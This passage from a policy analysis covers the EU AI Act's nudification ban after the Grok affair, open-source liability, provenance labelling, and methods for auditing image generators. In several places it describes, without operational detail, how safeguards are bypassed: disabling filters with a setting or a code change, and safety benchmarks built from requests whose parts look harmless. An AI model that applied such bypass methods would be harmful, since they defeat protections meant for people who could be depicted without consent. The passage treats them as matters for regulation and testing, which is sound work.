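- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably, allowing for reasonably foreseeable misuse, and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

Foreseeable misuse never moves a device to a higher class under the MDR, whereas under Article 5 of the AI Act it can determine whether a provider may sell a system at all. The closest parallel in device law is Annex XVI, but it lists products without a medical purpose by type, regardless of what users will do with them.

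Auditors can test whether a prohibited output is "reproducible" by repeating each request many times, varying the wording and recording how often the safeguards fail. The failure rate matters because one prohibited picture in thousands of attempts might be an accident, whereas a request that works half the time shows how the system normally behaves.

The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the outcome, while the preamble accepts measures that are in line with the state of the art and demonstrably prevent it or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Neither gives a number for how often safeguards may fail. Grok posted about 490,000 images a day in early January, so even one prohibited image in every 10,000 would mean 49 a day. A small service with the same failure rate might produce one a month. A regulator could reasonably expect a lower failure rate from the larger service,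 because it can afford better safeguards and each weakness affects more people.

The preamble also sets higher expectations for a provider that keeps control of its system, for example by running it through a website. Such a provider might have to track and report misuse. This is sensible because xAI could see requests arriving and X could switch functions off.

### Users, police and auditors

Deployers have a narrower duty. The AI Act forbids them to use a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material, including by getting around its safeguards. A photographer does not break this rule by using a badly protected generator for ordinary portraits, or by getting a prohibited picture by accident.

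Only professional users count as deployers, so the rule does not cover someone who uses an image generator at home to undress a classmate in a photograph. Most people who sent requests to Grok were presumably private users too. They are instead subject to criminal law and national rules on privacy and image rights, which the preamble leaves in place.

A defence exists for child sexual abuse material where national law treats an activity as legitimate, which can include police work and, according to the preamble, tests of whether a system complies with the ban. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), from the international network of reporting hotlines, also mentions authorised testing. Auditors need this protection because they can't measure how often a filter fails without trying to make it fail. But the defence depends on each country's law, so a test that is lawful in one member state might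 be a crime in another. An audit scheme for image generators would have to settle who may run these tests before requiring them.

The prohibition on intimate images of adults has no equivalent exception for testing. Auditors can avoid the problem by using photographs of adult volunteers who consent to the test. A photograph does not show whether its subject has consented, so the generator's response to a volunteer's picture is good evidence of how it would respond to a stranger's.

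### Which images the ban leaves out

Consent makes an intimate image lawful, provided it is free, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. A provider that intends its system for making nude images of consenting adults must distribute it in a way that lets people reliably collect and prove that consent, and a checkbox labelled "I have permission" would hardly be enough.

The preamble also excludes many medical uses, such as anatomical simulations and mammograms. In exceptional cases, such as an emergency, doctors may use these systems on a patient who cannot consent. This exclusion depends on the setting, because a naked image used for diagnosis in a hospital could be an act of abuse on a social network.

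The ban also does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, or nudes of people who do not exist or cannot be identified. The realism test applies to the person's face, voice or body, so an unrealistic setting, such as the moon, would not exempt a realistic nude. Improving the contrast of an existing intimate photograph is allowed, but editing it to expose more of the person is not.

The most important exclusion for the Grok affair is partial nudity. The ban on intimate images does not cover a realistic picture of someone in a bikini unless it reveals intimate parts (including exposed buttocks) or shows sexually explicit activity. Many of the images in the three counts were probably of this kind, so even if the ban had applied in January, Grok could have lawfully produced a large share of the pictures that led to it. The private app and website, where users could still make sexual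 content after X restricted the public account, would probably have been easier to prosecute.

The narrow wording makes sense because shops use AI to show customers in swimwear, satirists put politicians in ridiculous clothes, and Musk's own bikini picture was harmless. The preamble justifies the ban's limit on free expression on the grounds that it applies only to realistic images of identifiable people that increase nudity or explicitness without consent. A ban on every suggestive picture would be much harder to justify.

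But the ban leaves a real harm to other laws. A woman whose colleagues see a generated image of her in a bikini, covered in fake fluids, may feel nearly as humiliated as if the image were nude. The DSA is better suited to such pictures on X, because its risk duties include gender-based violence and apply even if some of the pictures are legal. Audits should therefore check more than whether a generator breaks Article 5.

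### Did the EU need another law?

Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed more AI regulation when it had not enforced its existing rules. X had a duty to assess Grok before launch. According to her analysis, X ignored that duty for years, and it might ignore a new law as well.

This argument is strong for Grok on X, but it does not work for separate nudification apps. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* points out that the DSA can deal with AI tools built into the platforms it covers, but not with similar tools outside them. The AI Act fills that gap because it applies to the provider of the tool, wherever the pictures end up. Enforcing the DSA also requires establishing whether a platform managed its risks, which can take years, while Article 5 of the AI Act lets an authority act against a product because of what it does.

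Even so, the first days of enforcement support Vergnolle's doubts. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten leading nudification websites were still accessible on the afternoon of 2 December. The ten sites had over 38 million visits in October, more than six million of them from the EU. The one site that appeared to be gone was governed by Estonian law. The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation did the research for Green members of the European Parliament, who want tougher enforcement.

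The ban has applied for only one day, which is too soon to judge it, but the providers had known about it since July. Many of them may be outside the EU and hard to fine, so the Commission has started with the companies that help people find the apps. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announces requests for information under the DSA, asking Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta how they prevent the apps from spreading.

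National authorities and the AI Office enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. People and organisations can complain to an authority or go directly to court, whereas patients have no such right under the procedures for disputing a medical device's class. But a victim still has to find out which system made the picture.

### Providers of open-source models

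AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* calls for a ban on AI that "can be used" to create sexual deepfakes. The organisation notes that people make them with general software, such as face-swapping apps, as well as with apps advertised for the purpose. Taken literally, the proposed ban would cover almost every capable image generator, including Stable Diffusion in a radiology laboratory.

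The preamble to the EU ban says providers may still develop the technical ability to generate images, and it ties liability to foreseeable output combined with poor safeguards. This is the right choice. A model that has learned human anatomy from art and medical pictures can usually draw a naked body, so a rule against the ability alone would prohibit harmless tools along with abusive ones.

AlgorithmWatch's other concern is liability for modified models. In their paper for the organisation, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann wanted whoever removes the safeguards to be liable. The regulation partly achieves this. A company that strips out a model's filters and sells the result as an undressing app is the provider of a system intended for prohibited material. The publisher of the original model would be liable only if its own system met the foreseeable-output test.

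However, removing a safeguard does not always shift liability away from the provider. Providers must account for foreseeable ways around their safeguards that need no significant technical modification. If users can disable a filter by changing a setting or lying in the request, the provider cannot simply blame them. The AI Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not apply to Article 5.

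The preamble makes some allowance for how a provider releases its system. When people get around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the system, "including its release and distribution strategy", and the preamble gives open-source releases as the example. A publisher of downloadable weights could improve the next version, warn the websites that host its model, or take down its own copy of the old version.

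It is hard to decide what counts as a significant modification. Disabling Stable Diffusion's filter can take a single change to the code, which seems minor. Making a deepfake variant means training extra weights, which sounds significant, but hobbyists have done it thousands of times on home computers. Judging modifications by how much they change the model would free the original publisher from liability for most variants. More publishers would be liable if the test were instead how much skill and effort an ordinary user needs to make the modification.

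Effort is the better test because it better indicates whether misuse is foreseeable. It would still need a limit, or publishers might become responsible for every abuse that someone else has packaged into a simple program. The Commission published draft guidelines on the day the bans took effect and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027, so providers have to comply before they have the final guidance.

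The ban may not cover a file of weights, because Article 5 prohibits AI systems and the AI Act treats models and systems separately. This argument is weak for a publisher that also supplies a program for running the weights, and stronger for one that publishes only the weights. However, the preamble mentions open-source releases, which suggests that legislators did not mean to exempt such publishers entirely.

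### The audit tier for a general assistant

If a regulator had set audit tiers for image generators by 2025 and let providers declare the deployment setting, xAI would presumably have described Grok as a general assistant for the public. A scheme that reserved strict audits for hospitals, newsrooms and employers would then have put Grok in the lowest tier. The AI Act would have led to much the same result, because it does not class a general chatbot as high-risk.

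The declaration, covering only the users and their purpose, would have left out the features that made Grok dangerous. Users had other people's photographs in front of them and could alter one with a short request, and Grok then published the result for them. Most of the people at risk were not users of the assistant.

A regulator that treated a general assistant as intended for every use would have put Grok in the highest tier. But it would have put every other general image generator there too, so auditors would have had no reason to look at Grok first.

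A better definition of the setting would use facts that an auditor can check, such as whether users can upload photographs of strangers, whether the system publishes its output automatically, and whether it is open to anyone or only to people whose identity the provider knows. Grok's account on X would have been near the top on all three. The answers would have changed on 8 January, when X restricted the function to paying users, and the regulator could have taken this into account without waiting for a new model.

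Tiering by deployment setting alone would still have ranked Grok's private app too low. The app would have been placed below the Grok account on X because its pictures did not go straight to a public timeline, even though people could use it to make more explicit images. A minimum tier for any system that realistically alters photographs of identifiable people would cover both the app and the account.

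Under device law, a regulator judging Grok's declared purpose could have looked beyond the word "assistant", because advertising counts as evidence of what a product is for. Vergnolle cites an announcement of a "spicy mode" for Grok's video generator, which a strict regulator might have read as a claim about sexual content. But an advertisement for adult entertainment does not show that people will use the product to undress strangers in images, and a more discreet company would not have published one.

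The timing of an audit matters as much as its tier. Grok posted about 35,000 images a day in the nine days before Musk's post and about 14 times as many in the nine days after it. An auditor who visited once a year would almost certainly have missed the change. The DSA's duty to report before launching a risky function is a better trigger, but it would miss a function that becomes dangerous only when people find a new use for it. The provider should also have to tell the auditor when use rises suddenly or complaints of one kind accumulate, much as device manufacturers must report serious incidents within days.

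An auditor with an ordinary account and a few volunteers' photographs could have tested in an afternoon whether Grok undressed people on request. An audit of the company, like those notified bodies carry out for medical devices in class IIa and above, might have revealed the risk even earlier. According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while the service had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year.

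## Generated pictures that travel from one use to another

Grok generated its pictures and published them on the same social network, so a regulator could see the setting in which they did harm. Most image generators give the user a file, which can end up anywhere. Someone may generate a picture of a bombed city for a talk, and a website may publish it a week later as a photograph of a real attack. The central objection to tiering audits by deployment setting is that a regulator can find out where people make pictures, but not where those pictures will later mislead someone. A picture can reach a new setting even if nobody copies or retrains the model that made it, as people did with Stable Diffusion.

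### War pictures from a stock library

Adobe Stock is an online library where photographers and illustrators upload pictures that customers pay to use. It began accepting AI-generated pictures in 2022. Contributors keep 33 per cent of the price, or between 33 cents and $26.40 per download, according to Thubron in *AI-generated images from Israel-Hamas conflict sold on Adobe Stock*.

In autumn 2023, during the war between Israel and Hamas, the Australian news outlet Crikey searched Adobe Stock for "Palestine". The first result was a realistic picture of a missile attack on a city, titled "Conflict between Israel and Palestine generative AI". Most of the results for "Israel-Palestine conflict" were AI-generated, according to PetaPixel's *Adobe Stock is Selling AI-Generated Images of the Israel-Hamas Conflict* (2023).

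A contributor had uploaded the missile picture and presumably generated it too. Adobe required contributors to declare AI-generated pictures and displayed a notice next to them on its site. Vice's *Adobe Is Selling AI-Generated Images of Violence in Gaza and Israel* reports that the content guidelines covered rights to people, places and property but did not mention ongoing wars. The picture therefore seems to have complied with Adobe's terms.

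A handful of small news sites, blogs and newsletters then published the picture without saying it was AI-generated. Crikey could not tell whether they knew. Adobe's notice was on Adobe's own web page, so readers of these outlets never saw it.

The websites could have prevented this most easily, by adding a caption. Adobe's spokesperson told Vice that the pictures had carried an AI label both when contributors submitted them and when Adobe offered them for sale. That label helps customers, but not the people who later see the pictures without it. Adobe could have required customers to keep the label, or refused realistic pictures of a war in progress. The company behind the generator could have done the least, since a novelist or a film designer may have a good reason to ask for a picture of a bombed city.

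Israel really was bombing Gaza, so the picture probably deceived few readers about the basic facts. The greater danger is that people who discover such fakes will start to doubt real photographs of the war.

### The false explosion near the Pentagon

On the morning of 22 May 2023, a picture of black smoke beside a large building spread on Twitter (now X) with false reports of an explosion near the Pentagon. The Washington Post's *A tweet about a Pentagon explosion was fake. It still went viral* (2023) reconstructs what happened.

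An account called OSINTdefender, with 336,000 followers, posted the picture at 10:04. Its owner said the report came from another user on the chat service Discord, and the picture from the Facebook page of someone who claimed to work nearby. That page has since disappeared. At 10:06 an account named Walter Bloomberg posted a similar report, which received at least 730,000 views. Another account, Bloomberg Feed, had no connection with the news agency but displayed a blue "verified" badge, which anyone could buy for $8 a month. The Russian state broadcaster RT also repeated the story.

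Share prices fell briefly. The S&P 500 went from 0.02 per cent up at 10:06 to 0.15 per cent down three minutes later, according to Punching Up's *A fake burning Pentagon shows AI's potential to render truth a flaming* (2023). The Dow Jones lost 85 points within four minutes and recovered just as quickly. Snopes (2023), a fact-checking site, says only that the picture may have caused the dip. The timing makes this likely, but share prices also move by a fraction of a per cent on mornings without fake news.

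A captain in the local fire department got his first call about the reported explosion at 10:10, found no emergency calls on the system, and published a denial at 10:27. The market had recovered by then. The Pentagon's police force reposted the denial, but it had only 78,000 views by the afternoon, about a tenth as many as Walter Bloomberg's false report.

Nobody has established who made the picture or with which tool. Experts judged it AI-generated from its visual errors, and the building in it does not look much like the Pentagon. The picture may never have carried a label, but people lost sight of the fact that it came from an unknown person's Facebook page, because each larger account that repeated it made it look more reliable. Those accounts could have checked before posting, and Twitter could have stopped selling badges that people mistook for proof of identity.

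Renée DiResta, who studied online misinformation at Stanford, told the newspaper that anyone with Photoshop experience could have made the picture, and probably a better one. If she is right, even a strict audit of the generator might not have prevented the hoax. But image generators let people without that skill make such pictures, and many more of them.

### A picture from Gemini passed off as a protest

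In a more recent case, journalists did identify the generator. During deadly protests in Pakistan-administered Kashmir in October 2025, people on social media shared a picture of men marching with flags and torches. The news agency AFP found that someone had made it with Google's chatbot Gemini, according to RNZ (2025). When AFP checked the picture with Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, both labelled it a genuine image of the protest.

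Google's SynthID system puts an invisible mark in generated pictures, but The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that in the same month the public could not use the tool that detects the mark. People who saw the protest picture therefore had no way to find out whether it carried the mark. Whoever first presented the picture as a photograph was mainly to blame, but Google was in a much better position to help than the unknown company behind the Pentagon picture. It could have opened its detector to the public or connected it to the chatbot that people were asking.

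A provider would probably describe Gemini's deployment setting as general assistance and Adobe Stock's as commercial illustration. Neither description includes breaking news, where the pictures did harm.

### How a medical device stays traceable

A device may also end up far from where its manufacturer first sold it, but it can still be identified. Under Article 27 of the MDR, nearly every device has a unique device identifier (UDI), a code on the label and packaging, and on the device itself if hospitals reuse it. One part of the code identifies the manufacturer and model, and the other the production batch or individual item.

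Importers and distributors must be able to tell the authorities who supplied them with a device and which companies, hospitals or health professionals they supplied it to. Hospitals must record the UDIs of class III implants, and patients with most kinds of implant receive a card that includes the code. If a manufacturer discovers a fault in one batch of heart valves, it can find the hospitals that bought them, and the hospitals can find the patients.

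The system is less complete for cheap products. Nobody records who bought a packet of plasters at a chemist's, although the packet still shows the manufacturer and batch.

Nothing comparable happens to a generated picture. A website can publish a copy without dealing with the person who made it, and the copy still works without any label that came with it. Adobe could stop selling the missile picture, but it could not recall the copies already on other websites. Without UDIs, it would also be hard to protect patients under device law, however carefully notified bodies had inspected the factory.

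### What Article 50 requires of each party

The nearest equivalent for pictures is Article 50 of the AI Act, under which providers must mark generated pictures and make them detectable, and deployers must disclose deepfakes. Deployers need a visible label because they cannot rely on the provider's invisible mark.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret "deepfake" broadly. The person or event in the picture need not be real, as long as it could plausibly exist and the picture could mislead people. The deployer does not have to intend any deception. A realistic missile attack on an invented street would qualify, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower would not. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

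The table applies them to the kinds of people and companies involved in the three cases.

| Party | Role under the AI Act | Duty under Article 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Company that offers the image generator | Provider | Mark the output and make detection possible |
| Contributor who regularly sells AI-generated pictures | Deployer | Visibly label deepfakes |
| Stock library that only hosts the pictures | Neither | None, but encouraged to preserve marks and labels |
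| Website that buys a picture and publishes it | Neither, unless it controlled the use of the generator | None, but encouraged to inform readers |
| Private person who makes a deepfake and posts it on social media | Exempt | None |
| Social network or broadcaster that passes it on | Neither | None, but encouraged to preserve marks and labels |

The law therefore places most of its duties at the start of the chain. In the Adobe case, Article 50 would still not require the websites that left out the warning to include it, though consumer law, national media law or professional rules might.

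The contributor's duty depends on the expected audience. Deployers must consider the people they can reasonably expect to see a deepfake, but not those who see it because a third party unexpectedly passes it on. A picture in a company newsletter therefore does not need a label designed for the whole internet. This is sensible for the newsletter, but it bases the duty on the original setting and leaves out some later ones. A stock picture is different because the contributor sells it for others to publish and should expect their readers to see it. The European Commission suggests that deployers use contracts with distributors to keep labels visible, which could have preserved the warning in the Adobe case.

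The exemption for scientific research creates a similar gap. The AI Act does not cover AI systems developed and used solely for research, or their output, so a laboratory can generate unmarked chest X-rays. If someone later uses the images for another purpose, the duties in Article 50 apply, but the unmarked files already exist, and a doctor who receives one may not recognise it as synthetic.

### The Code of Practice

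The voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, published on 10 June 2026, sets out how companies can meet these duties. The European Commission has accepted it as adequate, so signatories can rely on it to show that they comply. According to the Commission, companies that don't sign have to convince the national authorities that their own methods work.

Providers that sign the Code normally apply at least two kinds of mark, because no single technique meets all the legal requirements (Jones Day, *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling AI-Generated*, 2026). The first is metadata, information stored in the file alongside the picture, which the provider digitally signs so that others can detect tampering. The second is an invisible watermark in the picture itself.

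IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, lists further commitments. If a user uploads a picture that already has metadata marks, the provider must keep the marks where technically feasible. Providers must also offer free detection. Fact-checkers now have to try each company's detector in turn, so signatories have until 2 February 2027 to set up a shared way of finding the right one. Deployers agree to use a visible icon or label.

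This metadata is closer to a UDI than anything pictures had before, but it gives much less information. It has to show that AI made or altered the picture, but nobody has to record what happened to the picture afterwards. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation, objected to this when commenting on an earlier draft of the Code. It wanted a compulsory record of the tools and editing steps, with protection for any data about the people involved. The final Code leaves that record optional.

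WITNESS is right to distinguish a record of the tools used, which would help a picture editor judge a file, from a register of who generated each picture, which would endanger anonymous satirists and people documenting abuses. Device law faces less of this conflict because a distributor reveals little by recording which hospital bought a batch of valves.

Compliance also depends largely on the companies' own checks. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, notes that signatories test their own marks and detectors before they put a generator on the market. This resembles the self-declaration for class I medical devices.

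By 18 November 2026, the Code had 266 signatories, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers. The signatories included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, the developer of Flux. Adobe, Midjourney, Stability AI and xAI were not on the list, while Adobe's competitor Getty Images had signed both sections. A company can comply with the law without signing, so its absence from the list does not prove that its pictures are unmarked.

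Loupia (2026) reports in *L'UE impose un marquage pour les contenus générés par IA* that older generators, including OpenAI's, have had to mark their output since 2 December.

### Do marks and labels survive?

A mark helps the public only if it stays in the file after posting and editing, and if someone reads it and displays the result. Journalists have tested both. The Washington Post posted a marked video from OpenAI's Sora on eight platforms. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and repeated the test for *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. GDN Online reports that Reuters tested Meta's new detector on pictures from Meta's own generator. In *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, Indicator and WITNESS checked which providers offered a detector.

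| Test | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post, October 2025 | 1 video on 8 platforms | No platform kept the provenance data; one showed a notice, inside the video's description |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on 5 platforms | 169 correctly labelled (33%); the best platform, Pinterest, labelled 55% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos on 5 platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, Instagram 15 of 105 (14%) |
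| Reuters, July 2026 | 40 images | Detector recognised all 40 originals but missed 55% of them after an ordinary edit |
| Indicator and WITNESS, August 2026 | 13 providers, 243 tests | 7 appeared to have no public detector; among the rest, only one detector recognised all of its company's images |

These samples are small, and with 40 images, the true failure rate in the Reuters test could be from about 40 to 70 per cent. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that its watermark should survive common edits, though heavier edits may destroy it.

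The platform results are still discouraging, because nobody in these tests was trying to hide anything. Many of the failures came from poor coordination. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) explains that Meta's generator stored its notice in one metadata format and Google's and OpenAI's in another, while most platforms read only one of the two. LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta. IPTC maintains one of the formats, but its recommendation that generators use both is sound and should cost companies little.

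All five tests took place before the December deadline, so they do not show that Article 50 has failed, but they do show a problem that the deadline leaves unsolved. Nearly every commercial generator must now mark its pictures, but Article 50 does not oblige social networks to display the marks. Some may do so anyway. YouTube now automatically labels AI-generated videos, even if the uploader does not disclose them, according to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* (2026). California adopted a law in 2025 that will require large platforms to make such information conspicuous. The EU should do the same, because a platform can read a mark once on behalf of millions of viewers.

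Partial labelling is probably better than none. Sarah Barrington, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Reuters that catching even 90 per cent of cases would be a great leap from zero. But a platform that labels half of its AI-generated pictures may lead users to believe the rest are real.

Journalists cannot safely fill the gap with general detection tools. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, tested five of them on authentic pictures. Together the tools wrongly labelled 13 per cent of the pictures as AI-generated, and the worst tool was wrong 40 per cent of the time. An army accused of bombing a hospital could use such a result to dismiss a genuine photograph.

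Publishers may have a commercial reason to preserve information about a picture's origin. In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026) showed each participant six previews of news articles, with or without details of the picture's origin. C2PA is the industry's main standard for signed metadata. The details made pictures seem more credible and increased trust in the news source. This helps honest publishers, but it doesn't prove that readers got better at spotting fakes.

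### Should the generator's auditors worry about reuse?

Providers can reasonably reply that most generated pictures presumably never leave a harmless setting such as a slide show, a game or a family chat. Thubron's search of Adobe Stock for the conflict returned almost 1,000 results, while Crikey's report of unlabelled reuse concerned one picture on a handful of small sites. Nobody traced the other pictures, so these figures don't give a rate of misuse, but they hardly suggest that every war illustration becomes false news. Tiers based on the worst possible reuse would again put all realistic generators in the top tier, and a queue for auditors would soon form, like the one for laboratory tests.

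The second part of the reply is that publishers also have duties. A news site that prints a picture of a bombed city vouches for it, and its editors know far more about the story and the readers than the generator's provider does. This argument is convincing for Adobe's customers, who had bought a file with "generative AI" in its title. It would be fair to extend Article 50 to anyone who professionally publishes a deepfake after being told it is AI-generated. The rule would require no new technology, and a publisher that had been deceived would not break it.

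The argument works less well for the Pentagon and Kashmir pictures, which spread through social media accounts, many of them anonymous and few with an editor. A duty on publishers comes too late if the audience has seen the picture or traders have sold their shares. The provider's mark may then be the only warning the file could still contain.

Auditors should therefore test the marks of any generator that lets users export realistic pictures, even if its declared setting is harmless. The deployment setting can still determine how much else they test. The European Commission's guidelines make a similar distinction, exempting material used only inside closed industrial and product-development workflows, such as the intermediate stages of a film, but not the final output. A light audit is easier to justify for a research tool that keeps its scans on the hospital's servers than for one that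 lets users download them.

This part of the audit would be cheap. The auditors could post pictures on commonly used platforms, download them again and count how many the provider's detector still recognises. They would need more than the 40 pictures Reuters used, because even if all 40 had passed, the true success rate could have been as low as 93 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of pictures keep a readable mark, an auditor would need to test 59 randomly chosen pictures and find no failures.

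## What audits of image generators measure, and which results hold in another setting

A provider's detector either recognises a mark or misses it, so auditors can report the result as a percentage. Most other properties of an image generator are harder to measure. Auditors mainly test how it depicts people, how often it carries out harmful requests, whether it copies its training pictures, and whether its pictures match what users asked for. Each result applies to one version of a model with specific surrounding software, and may be wrong for another application that uses the same weights.

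### How generators depict people

Audits usually measure the share of pictures that show a given group, such as women, and compare it with a benchmark. Two early studies established this method. In one of them, *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) generated 100 faces with Stable Diffusion for each of ten occupations and compared them with US labour statistics. Their program classified 99 per cent of the generated software developers as white, while 56 per cent of American software developers describe themselves as white.

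In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues tested three image generators on 146 occupations. To avoid assigning a sex or ethnicity to people who do not exist, they made 2,040 reference pictures from prompts that named both, and had a program sort these into 24 groups by appearance. They then checked which groups the occupation pictures resembled. In the middle fifth of occupations, women hold 47 per cent of the jobs, but only 32 per cent of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 6 per cent of those from OpenAI's DALL·E 2 fell into groups associated with women.

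Suppose an auditor generates 500 pictures of engineers and counts 20 women, or 4 per cent. The 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 500), or about 1.7 percentage points, so the generator's true share is probably between 2.3 and 5.7 per cent. Women hold 16 per cent of US engineering jobs, so chance cannot plausibly explain the gap. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) reports similar shares for four versions of Stable Diffusion. In tests of 100 pictures of engineers per version, only 3 or 4 per cent of the engineers were women.

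The margin of error accounts for chance but not for mistakes in labelling the pictures. Gupta and Brown's face-analysis program agreed with a human reviewer on 48 of 50 pictures. If such a program mistook 4 per cent of men for women, it would count about 20 women in 500 pictures from a generator that drew only men.

The choice of benchmark can matter more than either kind of error. In *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, Peinl (2025) complains that researchers simply assume an equal split is desirable. Fewer than 3 per cent of professional firefighters in Germany are women, so a generator that matched the workforce would look extremely biased if the benchmark were 50 per cent. A publisher of children's books about careers may still want the equal split. An auditor should state which benchmark applies and why.

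### What recent audits found

The wording of a prompt can reverse an audit's result. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) generated 400 images from each of four seemingly interchangeable prompts with both Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5, for 400 images per prompt per model.

| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99% | 14% |
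| "an individual" | 92% | 10% |
| "a person" | 64% | 1% |
| "someone" | 28% | 0.5% |

OpenAI's generator hardly ever drew women when prompted with "a human being", but drew a large female majority when prompted with "someone". Generating more pictures from either prompt alone would not have revealed this difference. Gupta and Brown recommend using at least three to five wordings. Results by race were similar for OpenAI's generator and Gemini. A program classified about 96 per cent of the people as white, although the measured skin tones were darker on average in Gemini's pictures.

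Newer models are not reliably fairer. Gupta and Brown generated 8,000 pictures across 20 occupations and found that men made up 77 per cent of the people drawn by Stable Diffusion 1.5, 81 per cent for the later SDXL and 70 per cent for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. *BiasIG* (2026), which also covers SDXL, reports that most of its eight models were fairly balanced by sex but weak on racial diversity. The two audits used different prompts and scores, so a statement such as "SDXL is balanced by sex" means little unless it specifies which prompts and scores were used.

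Automatic scores can miss what people notice. Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues examined 51,300 faces from 27 generators in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026). Their prompts combined 14 racial, ethnic and national categories with two sexes and eight occupations, and never mentioned looks. For every generator, faces prompted as white scored higher for attractiveness than those prompted as Black or Nigerian on both main automatic measures.

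On the same automatic measures, Midjourney's tendency to make everyone unusually attractive appeared to weaken between versions 6 and 8, as the attractiveness gap between its images and photographs of real people fell from 0.88 to 0.36 standard deviations. In human ratings, however, the gap grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points on a seven-point scale. An auditor using only the automatic scores would have reported an improvement that people did not see. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) likewise found only a partial match between standard measures and users' ratings of five generators.

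### How often harmful requests succeed

Auditors test safeguards by submitting a fixed set of requests that the generator should refuse and counting how many produce a harmful picture. In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) wrote 6,802 scenarios and tested 15 models that handle both text and pictures on them. Three AI models rated the results, and their ratings closely matched those of human reviewers on a smaller set. The table gives the share of requests that produced harmful pictures for two commercial models, both since superseded, and one open model.

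| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 | OmniGen2 (open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a picture from text | 26% | 44% | 56% |
| Editing a picture | 29% | 52% | 45% |
| Combining several pictures | 35% | 44% | 26% |
| Editing over several turns | 31% | 54% | 17% |

Each task had 781 scenarios, so GPT-5's 26 per cent has a margin of error of about three points. That margin applies only to requests like those in the test, which were deliberately difficult. The researchers wrote requests whose parts looked harmless separately, because simple filters already catch obviously harmful ones. The figures therefore do not show how often ordinary users get harmful pictures.

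OmniGen2 looks safer than GPT-5 at editing over several turns, but Lee and colleagues warn that a low rate of harmful output may only mean that a model failed to follow the instructions. Their severity scores support this. The judges gave 0 for a refusal and at least 1 for any picture, so GPT-5's average of 0.97 on this task is possible only if it refused at least a third of the requests. OmniGen2 averaged 1.29, so it can have refused very few. If its developers improved its editing without adding safeguards, it would probably become more dangerous.

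The choice of requests matters as much here as it does for bias. *FVH-Bench* (2026) tests requests for pictures that are not shocking in themselves but could help someone do harm, so a filter for nudity and gore would catch few of them. Eleven generators refused an average of 2.45 per cent of these requests, and the strictest, GPT Image 2, refused 5.38 per cent.

Auditors should also submit harmless requests and count the refusals. Otherwise a generator that refused everything would get a perfect score.

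### Copies of training pictures

Generators sometimes reproduce pictures from their training data, which can infringe copyright or expose private photographs. To find copies, auditors generate new pictures from the captions of training pictures and measure how similar the results are to the originals. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) describes early work in which Carlini and colleagues generated 500 pictures per caption.

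Audits for copying usually count a picture as a copy when its similarity score passes a chosen threshold, without establishing how often that happens by accident. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (Majhi and Bagchi, 2026) compares each suspected copy with control pictures that the model has not memorised. If 4 of 999 controls score at least as high as the suspect, the chance of a score that high without copying is about (1 + 4) / (1 + 999), or 0.5 per cent. The controls have to go through the same procedure as the suspect. When the researchers instead ranked each picture among random ones, they wrongly flagged 596 of 2,365 controls.

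With the right controls, a method that keeps the expected share of false alarms to 5 per cent confirmed that Stable Diffusion had copied 36 of 61 pictures in a benchmark. On average, no more than about two of the 36 should be mistakes. The benchmark consists of pictures already suspected of being copied, so the result does not mean that Stable Diffusion memorised more than half of its training data.

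This test needs access to the training pictures. Stable Diffusion's developers used a public collection, but an outside auditor of most commercial generators would need the provider's help.

### Whether pictures match the request

The simplest measure of fit is the share of pictures that contain what the user asked for. *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026) examines requests for a given number of objects. For requests above ten, people counted the objects in 80 pictures from FLUX.2 klein, a small downloadable model, and found the right number in 10. With so few pictures, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 22 per cent. On the same requests, 4 per cent of pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium had the right number.

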